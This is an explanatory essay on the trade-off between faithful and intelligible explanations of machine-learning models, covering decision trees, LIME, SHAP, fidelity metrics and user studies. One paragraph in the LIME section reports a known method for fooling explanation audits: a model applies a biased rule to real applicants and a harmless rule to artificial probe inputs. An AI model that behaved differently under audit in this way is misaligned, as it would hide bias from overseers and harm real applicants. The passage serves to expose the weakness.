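# Fidelity and intelligibility in explanations of machine-learning models: technical dumps, system cards and simplified narratives

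## The model, its descriptions and their readers

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account, in words, rules, diagrams or numbers, of what the model does or why it does it. Its two most important qualities are fidelity and intelligibility. Fidelity is how well the explanation matches the model, for a stated aspect of the model and a stated range of inputs; an explanation that matches well is called faithful. Intelligibility is how well a given reader can use the explanation to predict, question or correct the model. An explanation can have one quality without the other. A complete listing of a model's internal numbers is perfectly faithful but helps almost nobody. A one-line summary that everybody understands may be wrong about exactly the cases a reader cares about. Whether improving one quality must reduce the other is an old question in machine learning, and it matters in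 practice to anybody who has to judge a system from documents its maker wrote.

### What a trained model is

A model here is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. It might turn a loan application into a yes or no, or the start of a sentence into the next word. The weights and the program that runs them together determine the output for every input or, where the program picks at random among likely words, the odds of each word.

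Suppose a lender's model has two weights. It multiplies an applicant's income by 0.4 and debts by 0.7, subtracts the second result from the first, and approves anyone who scores above zero. A reader can understand the whole model at a glance. Debt counts against an applicant at nearly twice the rate that income counts in their favor. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, also multiplies and adds, but in many layers, each working on the results of the one before. A large language model has billions or even trillions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

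Training sets those values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes the process for language models. Researchers start with random weights, supply a huge amount of text and train the model on one simple task, predicting the next word of any snippet. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. People choose the data, the task and the network's design, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, so there is no specification to consult when it does something odd. A puzzled user of ordinary software can in principle find the responsible line of code and ask the programmer what it was for, but no such line exists for a language model's behaviour.

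Researchers can read every weight in a model and record how each component responds to a particular prompt, which is more than any neuroscientist can get from a brain. But Quanta Magazine reports that these numbers are not an explanation and are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### A decision, a mechanism, a pattern of behaviour

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to know different things. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) uses the example of a bank that turns down a loan application. If the bank tells the applicant that the algorithm returned a "no", it has given a reason, but one about as informative as a parent's "because I said so". The applicant wants an explanation of this single output, including what in the application led to the refusal and perhaps what would have changed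 it.

An engineer at the same bank may want to know about the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the model gets from the form to the score. An inspector may instead want to know the general pattern of behaviour: whom the model tends to refuse, how often it errs, and whether it treats similar people alike. Besold and Uckelman, following work by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, separate explanations of individual decisions from explanations of the system as a whole. They point out that before the model has made a decision, an explanation can normally cover only the system.

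The system as a whole needs to be divided again, into mechanism and behaviour, because understanding one is not enough to understand the other. Some scientists study language models only from outside, varying the prompts and observing the responses, much as a behavioural psychologist would. Others examine the network's internals, in the young field of mechanistic interpretability. The mechanisms they find are often untidy. According to Quanta Magazine, a model sometimes follows different procedures for variations of the same task, for no evident reason. An observer who saw only correct answers would have no reason to suspect this, and could easily mistake several skills for one, though each might fail in its own way.

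### Three forms of description

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot. If it posts the model's weights and the code that runs them for anyone to download, that is a technical dump, which is raw or nearly raw material with no account of what it means. If it publishes a report on the chatbot as released, covering the tests, the risks and the safeguards (the filters and monitors that surround the model), that report is a system card. By 2026, system cards often run to hundreds of pages. In one, the company might report that the chatbot refused 97 of 100 requests for help with a burglary while the filters were on. If the chief executive announces "our safest model yet", that is a simplified narrative, a brief account in ordinary language that leaves out most conditions and numbers. Here she has left out which test she is relying on, which filters were on and what she is comparing the model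 with.

Some simplified narratives are meant to explain rather than to sell. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that working with them is like growing a tomato, because you plant the seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works. The comparison quickly conveys that people set up the training but do not design the result. It leaves out that researchers can read and edit any weight in a network they have access to, whereas a gardener cannot read the state of every cell in a plant or alter one at will. Somebody who took the comparison literally would think models are harder to inspect than they are.

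Each form has its usual readers. Researchers are the ones who can use a technical dump, since they have the computers and training to run the weights, probe them and repeat tests. A regulator is more likely to read the system card, to see whether the company looked for a given danger and what it found. A business customer who wants to know whether the chatbot can handle her insurance claims will often start with the launch claims, then check the card for the one or two risks relevant to her business. Members of the public mostly encounter the simplified narrative, often second-hand in a headline.

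How intelligible each of the three forms is depends on the reader. Besold and Uckelman argue that whether a reason explains anything depends on what the person asking already knows and what she wants to do with the answer. In their example, someone asks why a car is red. "Because it reflects light of such a wavelength" suits a physics class but doesn't help in a car showroom, where the useful answer may be that the dealer had no other colour in stock. They conclude that no single answer from an automated system is guaranteed to explain its decision to everybody. A file of weights may be the right answer for an engineer who wants to reproduce a fault, while "our safest model yet" would not help her.

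### Two trade-offs that look alike

Writers on this subject often speak of "the" trade-off between performance and understanding. There are two, and they arise at different moments.

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability concerns which model to build. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe the usual view that a developer must choose between a class of models that predicts very well but is opaque and one whose workings people can follow but which predicts less well. Accuracy here means success on data the model was not trained on. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give a more exact version of the claim, which is that for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa.

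The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that for most tasks a simple model exists that does about as well as the opaque one, if people look for it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes a hospital model that gives her view some support. It predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of death by adding up separate contributions from factors such as age and medical history, each of which a doctor could inspect as a graph. Models of this type compete well with neural networks when the inputs are meaningful and moderately few. One graph appeared to show that asthma lowers the risk of dying, probably because asthma patients get prompt and aggressive treatment for lung trouble. A doctor who spotted the error could set the asthma term to zero. Crook and colleagues accept that opaque models are sometimes used thoughtlessly, but they doubt that Rudin's view extends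 to images and language, where decades of work with simpler methods never reached adequate performance. Grote and Buchholz think the conflict often disappears once developers specify closely what the model is for and where it will run. The present evidence does not seem to settle the dispute in general, though for chatbots nobody has a simple model to offer instead.

The trade-off between fidelity and intelligibility concerns how to describe a model that already exists. The choice affects how much of the truth about the model reaches the reader, but not the model's predictions. Weld compares building a model that people can read directly with keeping an inscrutable one and mapping it onto a simpler model that serves as the explanation. The mapping works with whatever technology currently performs best, but the explanation differs from the way the system actually operates, and the user has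 to wonder whether the explanation hides something important.

Giving up accuracy also has different consequences from giving up fidelity. A hospital that gives up accuracy for an interpretable model will misjudge a few more patients, whereas one that gives up fidelity for a readable summary keeps the same predictions, but its doctors may trust the model where they should not. An interpretable model still has to be described. The pneumonia model had 56 components, each readable, and Weld notes that even a model of this kind can overwhelm its reader if it has too many features. Somebody then has to decide which graphs to show.

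### From pruned trees to neural networks

Researchers studied the trade-off between fidelity and intelligibility well before there were chatbots to describe. Much of the early work used decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in "leaves", each of which gives an answer. Pruning replaces a whole branch with a single leaf that gives the most common answer on that branch. Engineers usually pruned trees to improve ones that had learned errors from messy data. In *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, Bohanec and Bratko (1994) instead pruned trees that were already exactly right so that people could follow them, partly because users of their decision-support software had asked to see its knowledge at several levels of detail.

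They measured a tree *T* by its size *s*(*T*), the number of leaves, and its accuracy

*a*(*T*) = 1 − *e*(*T*)/*E*,

where *E* is the number of examples and *e*(*T*) the number that the tree gets wrong. The task was to find the smallest pruned tree whose accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. Pruning can never raise *a*(*T*) in this set-up, since the full tree makes no errors, so each cut costs either some accuracy or nothing.

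The worked example comes from chess. The task is to decide whether a position is legal when the board holds only a White king, a White rook and a Black king, and it is White's turn to move. The position is illegal if the Black king is already under attack. There are 64³, or 262,144, ways to place the three pieces. A decision tree with four leaves classifies 98.45% of them correctly by testing whether the kings are touching, whether the rook shares a file (a column) with the Black king, and whether it shares a rank (a row). Adding a test for whether the rook and the White king stand on the same square raises the figure to 99.57%. The full tree needs twelve more nodes to gain the last fraction of a percent.

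That is a good trade for most purposes, but the remaining errors are all of one kind. The five-leaf tree gets wrong all of the roughly 1,100 positions in which the White king stands between the rook and the Black king and blocks the attack. A player who wanted to know about blocked attacks would find this description useless, even though it is 99.57% accurate overall.

The accuracy lost through simplification also varied with the subject. Bohanec and Bratko pruned trees built from rules that experts had supplied for real decisions, in fields such as personnel management and investment planning. In one group of 39 such trees, an average of about 10 leaves was enough for 90% accuracy. Trees of the same dimensions built from random data needed about 20, because random data lacks the regularities that allow real knowledge to be described briefly.

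In this work accuracy and fidelity were the same number, because the tree to be simplified was assumed to be correct. The two could differ once researchers turned to neural networks, which make mistakes. *Multiple-Knowledge Representations in Concept Learning* (Van de Merckt and Decaestecker, 1995) proposed using separate representations for classification and explanation. Its system used a neural network to classify and a set of rules to tell people approximately what the network had learned. Each rule was a set of ranges, such as "if *x* lies between 0 and 7 and *y* between 0 and 15, the answer is class 2". These ranges define a rectangular box, but the network's boundaries often slant, so a box small enough to contain no counterexample leaves out part of the region the network assigns to that class.

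How much it leaves out depends on the data. On 145 records of diabetes patients, with three possible diagnoses and five clinical measurements, the simplest rules were wrong in only 1% of cases. But they gave no answer in 49% of cases after training on small samples and 29% after training on larger ones, while the network was right in 98% and 99% of cases respectively. The pruned chess tree loses fidelity in a different way, because it gives an answer for every position without indicating which answers are wrong. The boxes leave gaps, but a reader can see when a case falls into one. The system could fill the gaps with more boxes, but this would make the description longer.

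At about the same time, Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity and accuracy separately in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, Trepan, treats the network as a black box, queries it as often as necessary, and grows a decision tree that imitates its outputs. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the tree is right, and fidelity is the share in which it gives the same output as the network. On heart-disease data the network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%, and the two agreed in 94.1%. In recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right in 90.6% of cases and the tree in 87.6%, but they agreed in only 85.7%. These figures imply that in about one case in eighteen the tree was right and the network wrong. Such cases raise the tree's accuracy but count against it as an explanation of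 the network, because a faithful explanation has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one and shown in its place, as Trepan's trees are. Besold and Uckelman place the pruned trees of 1994 and the box rules of 1995 in the same line of work as the trees Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled from neural networks in 2017. They add that the products of this work often remain quite technical and still require a good deal of expertise to understand. The early researchers had little evidence on that point. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted a tree's nodes and symbols instead. Bohanec and Bratko left it to future work to test whether people understand smaller trees better.

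## What makes an explanation faithful

Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity as the percentage of cases in which the explanation's output matched the model's. This is a sensible starting point, but the percentage for the same explanation and model can be very high or very low, depending on which cases are included.

### One sentence about 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender's model scores 1,000 loan applicants. It approves those who earn more than 30,000, unless they are under 25. Sixty applicants are under 25, and 50 of them earn more than 30,000. The lender tells the public that the model "approves applicants who earn more than 30,000."

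The lender's sentence matches the model's decision for all 940 applicants aged 25 or over. Among the 60 younger applicants, it matches only for the ten who earn 30,000 or less, whom the model rejects anyway. The overall match rate is therefore 95% (950 of 1,000), but the rate for under-25s is about 17%, so the opposite of what the sentence implies would be correct more often for them.

The calculation is easy to write down. Call the model *f*, the explanation *g* (read as a rule that gives an output for each input) and the set of inputs *D*. Then

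fidelity of *g* to *f* over *D* = (inputs in *D* for which *g* and *f* give the same output) ÷ (all inputs in *D*).

Only *D* differs between the 95% and 17% figures; *f* and *g* are the same. If the lender adds an age condition to the sentence, the figure rises to 100% for both groups.

| Explanation | Matches, all 1,000 applicants | Matches, the 60 under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| "It approves incomes above 30,000" | 95% | 17% |
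| "It approves incomes above 30,000 from people aged 25 or over" | 100% | 100% |
| "It rejects everyone under 25" | no answer for 940 of them | 100% |

### What a claim of fidelity has to specify

The claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete until someone specifies which inputs the explanation covers, which aspect of the model it describes, and in how much detail.

The aspect can be the model's outputs, its mechanism or its dispositions, meaning what it would do with inputs it has not yet received. An explanation can be faithful to one of these and not to another. Suppose the lender's model never reads an applicant's age. It rejects anyone with less than seven years of credit history, and in this pool those are exactly the people under 25. The longer explanation, with its age condition, still matches all 1,000 outputs, so checking it against those applicants would reveal no error.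 But it is wrong about the mechanism, and also about a disposition, because the model would reject a 45-year-old who moved to the country last year.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They identify three unstated assumptions behind the tests that language-processing researchers use for faithfulness. The one behind agreement scores is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without arguing for it, and the credit-history case is a reason to be wary of it. Two models that match on every input anyone has tried may differ on the next one, and even two programs that match on every possible input can compute their outputs differently. An agreement score is therefore good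 evidence about outputs on the inputs tested and weaker evidence about anything else. Checking an account of the mechanism requires examining the network's internals.

A fidelity score means little unless the reader knows how specific the explanation is, because a vague explanation can easily be faithful. "Income helps and youth hurts" is true of the lender's model, and hardly any output could contradict it, but an applicant earning 29,000 learns nothing from it about her chances.

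Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating fidelity as all or nothing. Researchers kept using counterexamples to show that particular explanation methods were unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail this way eventually. They argued that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. This is persuasive for a large network, but it doesn't apply to a model small enough to state in full, such as the lender's. They proposed grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by region of the input space. A method might then be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. The lender's sentence would get the highest grade for applicants aged 25 and over and a very low one for younger applicants.

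### Accuracy, plausibility and completeness

Trepan's decision trees showed that fidelity differs from accuracy, because a faithful explanation has to include the model's mistakes. If a lender's model rejects applicants under 25, including some who would have repaid, the explanation must still mention that rule.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. "It approves incomes above 30,000" is very plausible because most people expect a lender to work that way. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

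An explanation can also look wrong and still be faithful. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), describes a classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, would look absurd to a radiologist searching for a tumour if it highlighted that background, but it would correctly show what this flawed classifier relies on.

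Lago and colleagues recommend testing explanation methods for consistency (whether small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same), plausibility and fidelity, in that order, and showing doctors only the methods that pass all three. This saves doctors' time, but it seems risky. If the classifier has a hidden flaw, a method may score badly on plausibility because it exposes the flaw, and the developers may drop it before anyone measures its fidelity. Lago and colleagues also recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is the safer rule.

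Jacovi and Goldberg argue that fidelity tests should not involve human judgement of explanations. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

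An experimenter can test the fidelity of a prose explanation by giving people the input and the explanation, asking them to predict the model's output, and counting how often they are right. The score also depends on the readers' skill, but there may be no better way to measure fidelity here, because prose can't be run like a program to compare its outputs with the model's.

Training can make a model's explanations look much more plausible while improving its behaviour much less. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) studied image classifiers using pictures of clothes placed on photographic backgrounds, with added shortcuts such as a coloured square in the corner that usually revealed the answer. Training methods that penalised explanations for assigning importance outside the garment raised the garment's share of importance by up to 14 percentage points on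 average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that altered the training pictures, for instance by showing the garment alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

Completeness is how much of the model an explanation covers. The explanation "It rejects everyone under 25" is right in all 60 cases it applies to but doesn't cover the other 940. It is faithful for the cases it covers and misleads only a reader who mistakes it for the whole policy.

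In a narrower technical sense, an explanation is faithful if the shares it assigns to parts of the input add up to the difference in output it explains. Mathematicians call this property completeness. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, uses the Shapley value from game theory to split a model's output among the features of the input. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies the Shapley value to a language model that rates the mood of financial text from −1 to 1. The model gives 0.94 to a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter and −0.04 to a neutral version. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to 0.98, exactly the gap between the two scores. Completeness covers only one output of one model, and it doesn't guarantee that the shares are right, since 0.05 for "strong" and 0.95 for "earnings"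 would give the same total.

### Fitting a simple rule around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple surrogate near it. The result is a local explanation, meant to hold around one input and not over all of them. LIME picks the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*).

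Here *x* is the case to explain and *f* is the model. The weighting π<sub>*x*</sub> gives more weight to inputs closer to *x*. *L* measures how far *g*'s outputs are from *f*'s, weighted by π<sub>*x*</sub>. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, such as the number of features *g* uses. A low *L* means high fidelity near *x*, and a low Ω means a short explanation.

In practice the program makes many altered copies of *x*, runs each one through the model, weights the results by closeness and fits *g* to them, usually as a weighted sum of a few features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) write the misfit for this family of methods as the average, over the altered copies *z*, of

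π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

The lender's model illustrates the two terms. In this example, an approval counts as 1, a rejection counts as 0, and all 1,000 applicants have equal weight for now. The short rule, which uses only income, is wrong about 50 applicants, so its misfit is 0.05. The long rule, which adds the age condition, has no misfit. If Ω adds an amount *c* for each condition, the total is 0.05 + *c* for the short rule and 2*c* for the long one. The short rule therefore has the lower total, and is preferred, whenever *c* is more than 0.05.

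If π<sub>*x*</sub> counts only the 60 young applicants, as it might when *x* is a 23-year-old, the short rule's misfit rises to 0.83, while "it rejects everybody" fits perfectly and has no conditions. That explanation is locally faithful but would be a terrible description of the whole model. So whether the explanation mentions the age rule depends on *c* and π<sub>*x*</sub>, which the person running the method chooses.

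The altered copies are a weakness too, because many of them describe people who do not exist. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model's builder can exploit this to fool LIME and SHAP. The builder makes a model that applies a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to any input that looks artificial. LIME mostly queries artificial inputs, so its explanation describes the harmless rule. That explanation is faithful for the made-up applicants but badly unfaithful for the real ones, the only people the bias can hurt. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one reason to check such explanations before relying on them.

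### Removing features and scrambling weights

LIME and SHAP both assign an importance to each feature. One way to check an explanation is to remove features and see how much the output changes. It should change a lot for the features ranked highest and very little for those ranked lowest. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with something neutral, such as the average.

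Suppose the lender's average applicant is 41 and earns 42,000, and that the model uses age. It rejects a 22-year-old who earns 45,000, and the explanation attributes the rejection to her age. If we change her age to 41, the model approves her, but if we instead change her income to the average, it still rejects her, so the explanation passes the test.

A 22-year-old with an income of 20,000 is both too young and earning too little, and either is enough to get him rejected. Replacing only his age or only his income therefore changes nothing, so neither feature seems to matter when tested alone. Removing features cumulatively, which Lago and colleagues describe as a separate test, would reveal their effect, since the second removal turns the rejection into an approval. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the weakness to an assumption behind importance lists, that each part of the input contributes independently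 of the rest, though they say they do not necessarily endorse this assumption.

The replacement value can also distort the result. If a 22-year-old's file is changed to give the age as 41, it may resemble nobody in the training data, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model treats real applicants. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that a removal score tests how sensitive the model is to one chosen kind of change, and does not prove that an explanation is correct in general.

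Another check randomizes the model instead of altering the input. In a version that Julius Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018, described by Lago and colleagues, the tester replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it had learned, and then produces the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. For example, "Lenders care about income" would stay the same after any lender's model was randomized. A changed explanation proves much less, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

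None of these tests compares the explanation with a known correct answer. Lago and colleagues mention one that does, by running the explanation method on a transparent model whose rules anyone can read. For example, one could run LIME on the lender's model and see whether it finds the age rule. Missing the rule would be strong evidence against LIME, but finding it would be only weak evidence that LIME can faithfully explain a network with billions of weights.

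### When the tests disagree

Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on a program that looks for breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. When they randomised layers of the network, the program's accuracy suffered in a way that, on its own, would have suggested both methods were faithful. They then covered the area that each heatmap marked as most important. Accuracy fell for Ablation CAM but held up for Eigen CAM, so the program did not rely much on the area that Eigen CAM highlighted.

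A removal score can also be hard to read even when nothing contradicts it. Ralinirina and colleagues audited explanations of models that sort Malagasy records into four levels of malnutrition, using 83 features. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their fidelity score after removing the top *k* features is

*F*<sub>*k*</sub> = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *k* features)| ÷ |*f*(*x*)|.

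One of the models used XGBoost, a popular technique that combines many decision trees. With SHAP, its score was 0.620 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed 3 features, 82, or any number they tried in between. With LIME, it was almost identical. They blame overconfidence, arguing that the model's outputs lie so close to 0 or 1 that removing features shifts them by about the same fraction whichever features are removed, so the score no longer separates good explanations from bad ones. For some records, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, which supports their argument and makes any "top three" arbitrary. But the score could also be flat because the top three features determined the output and the other 79 added nothing, which would mean that SHAP and LIME had picked the right features. Removing three features at random would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

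A more basic problem is that Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the fidelity score in the opposite way to its formula. By the formula, the score is 1 when removing the supposedly important features changes nothing, which happens when those features are irrelevant. They read a score near 1 as a sign that removal noticeably shifts the prediction. When LIME scored 0.984 on a neural network after three removals, they concluded that the three features were important to the network, but by the formula the output had moved by less than 2%. Someone who saw only the scores could not have noticed that the scale might be reversed. They also average fidelity with stability, a measure of how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, although an explanation that is blank for an input and all its neighbours counts as perfectly stable. The dataset has only 253 records, too few to settle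 much about SHAP or LIME in general.

Two sound measures can also give different results for the same explanation. Koriche and colleagues distinguish fidelity error from relevance error. Fidelity error averages the gap between explanation and model over the whole neighbourhood of a case. Relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among only those neighbours that the explanation does not distinguish from the case. Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 applicants earn above 30,000. The short sentence has a fidelity error of 5% over the whole pool. But it mentions only income, so it does not distinguish an approved applicant from the rest of those 500. The model rejects 50 of them, so the relevance error is 10%. The relevance error is closer to what she would want to know, which is how far she can rely on "because of your income" for people like her.

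One study compared LIME with its own methods on 16 datasets, explaining ten predictions from each and using five features per explanation. LIME had a lower fidelity error than the study's main method on 14 datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15 and a tie on the other. On the Nomao dataset, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against the main method's 0.227, but its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225. The comparison was not neutral, because the study's methods were designed with relevance in mind and LIME ran on its default settings. Even so, whether a buyer picked LIME would usually depend on which of the two errors they used to choose.

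The reason is that their methods, unlike LIME, require an explanation to reproduce the model's output for the case it explains, *x*. Without this requirement, a formula can fit the neighbours of *x* better on average. LIME never exactly reproduced the model's output at *x* in the 160 cases, and in seven of the 80 classification cases it missed by more than half the distance between the two classes.

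For explanations that match the model's decision on the case being explained, Koriche and colleagues prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + *e*<sup>−σ</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> times the fidelity error, where *k* is the number of features in the explanation and σ sets how tightly the neighbours cluster around the case. With five features and σ = 1, the factor is 4.79. LIME exceeded it on one dataset, with a relevance error 5.22 times its fidelity error. A low fidelity error is therefore reliable evidence about relevance only if the explanation matches the decision in the case. The person concerned can often check this without mathematics. For example, a 23-year-old earning 45,000 who has just been turned down knows that "it approves incomes above 30,000" is wrong about her.

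## What makes an explanation intelligible

An explanation is intelligible to a particular reader to the extent that she can use it to predict the model's next output, say what change would alter that output, notice the model's mistakes, and decide when not to rely on it. The rejected 23-year-old, for example, could check the lender's one-sentence explanation against her own case.

The explanation "The model approves incomes above 30,000 from people aged 25 or over" gives a loan officer all four abilities. She can predict that the model will reject a 40-year-old who earns 28,000, and can tell him that another 3,000 a year would change the result. She can also see that the rule doesn't include debts, so if the model approves a man with an income of 31,000 and huge gambling debts, she can recognise a probable mistake. She may then decide to assess heavily indebted applicants herself.

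A reader can have one of these abilities without another. Weld considers defining intelligibility as the ability to predict a model's output for a given input, but prefers a "what if" test, under which a model is intelligible if a person can predict how a change to one feature will change the output and can reliably adjust that response. Anyone who can predict every output can also work out the effect of a change, by predicting the output before and after it, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a model judges the mood of a text by adding up weights for thousands of words. The sum is too long to do in one's head, but a reader could still look up the weight of "dreadful" and say which way the score would move if the writer deleted it.

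Weld also notes that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. If a program labels a photograph "indigo bunting", pointing to the colour blue helps somebody who expected a different bird. Somebody who wonders why the label wasn't "jeans" needs to hear about the wings and beak, since jeans are also blue.

### Length, features and readability

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can set or measure intelligibility directly. A designer can choose how many features a model uses and whether to display its workings, and an experimenter can measure what people then manage to do. Only an experiment can show whether the design choices affect people's performance. Designers often assume instead that a short explanation with few features is intelligible, because counting words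 or features is much easier than testing readers.

Readability formulas mostly reward short words and short sentences, so an explanation can score well even if readers can't act on it. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that blames a rejection on an income below 40,000 and a "character" that is too low. The words are easy, but an applicant who doesn't know how the lender measures character cannot dispute her score or improve it. Most formulas would rate the text as harder to read if it used "debt-to-income ratio" instead, but she could look up the term and calculate her own ratio.

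A text can also be intelligible to an engineer but not to a patient. An engineer who reads "creatinine of 2.1 added 0.8 to the log-odds of kidney failure" knows that this multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and she can check whether the program did so. A patient may not know that creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. "Your kidneys are not clearing waste well" would give him something to ask his doctor about, but the engineer could not use it to find a bug.

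Asking readers which explanation they prefer doesn't solve the problem. Weld reports that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people preferred explanations with one clause to those with several, even when the longer explanation was more probable.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up contributions from each flat's features. In the first two experiments, some participants used a version with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. Some could see the workings, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. For ordinary flats, all versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

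Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worse than those who saw no workings at all.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature model's workings followed it no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its workings hidden, although most would have done better to copy the model's answer. The experimenters also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

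| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correction of the overpriced flat by people who saw the workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction | Smaller |
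| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the weights overlook how unusual the flat is. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. Alternatively, people who had correctly guessed the model's high price may have become attached to that number. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, but people who saw the model's workings still did worse without a warning, so attachment to a guess cannot be the whole cause.

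The experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with laypeople as participants. The experimenters had designed the overpriced flat by reading the model's weights and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms. The same display helped them anticipate a mistake that many participants missed, probably because the experimenters were looking for one and had plenty of time.

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

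An earlier, much smaller study found that more detail helped. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) divided fidelity into soundness, or how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness, or how much the explanation covers. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to songs chosen by a music recommender and read explanations on paper. The recommender combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single tree that used only one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations covered more of the similar listeners used to choose each artist, and the most complete added an overview of the whole process.

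After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had chosen it. Participants were scored on these answers and a final questionnaire, with correct statements minus incorrect ones converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Kulesza and colleagues expected the soundest and most complete explanations to overload people and middling ones to work best. Instead, three of the four people given the soundest and most complete explanations were among the top four scorers, and most of those given middling ones scored near the bottom. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete also did badly. Those with complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average score but trusted their explanations least.

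With four or five people per version, this ranking is only suggestive. It also seems to conflict with the poor results for the visible eight-feature model. The different settings may explain this, though neither study tested that. Kulesza's participants spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them questions, whereas the people who priced flats worked alone online and gave quick numerical answers.

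Even the fullest explanations didn't stop participants from assuming that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Every participant made this error at some point, although all of them had a complete list of the recommender's inputs.

### When clarity ends an inquiry

Readers can also feel that they understand an explanation when they do not. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, explains why this feeling is dangerous. People have too little time and attention to investigate anything completely, so they need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they often use the sense of clarity for this, continuing to investigate while they feel confused and stopping once the matter seems clear.

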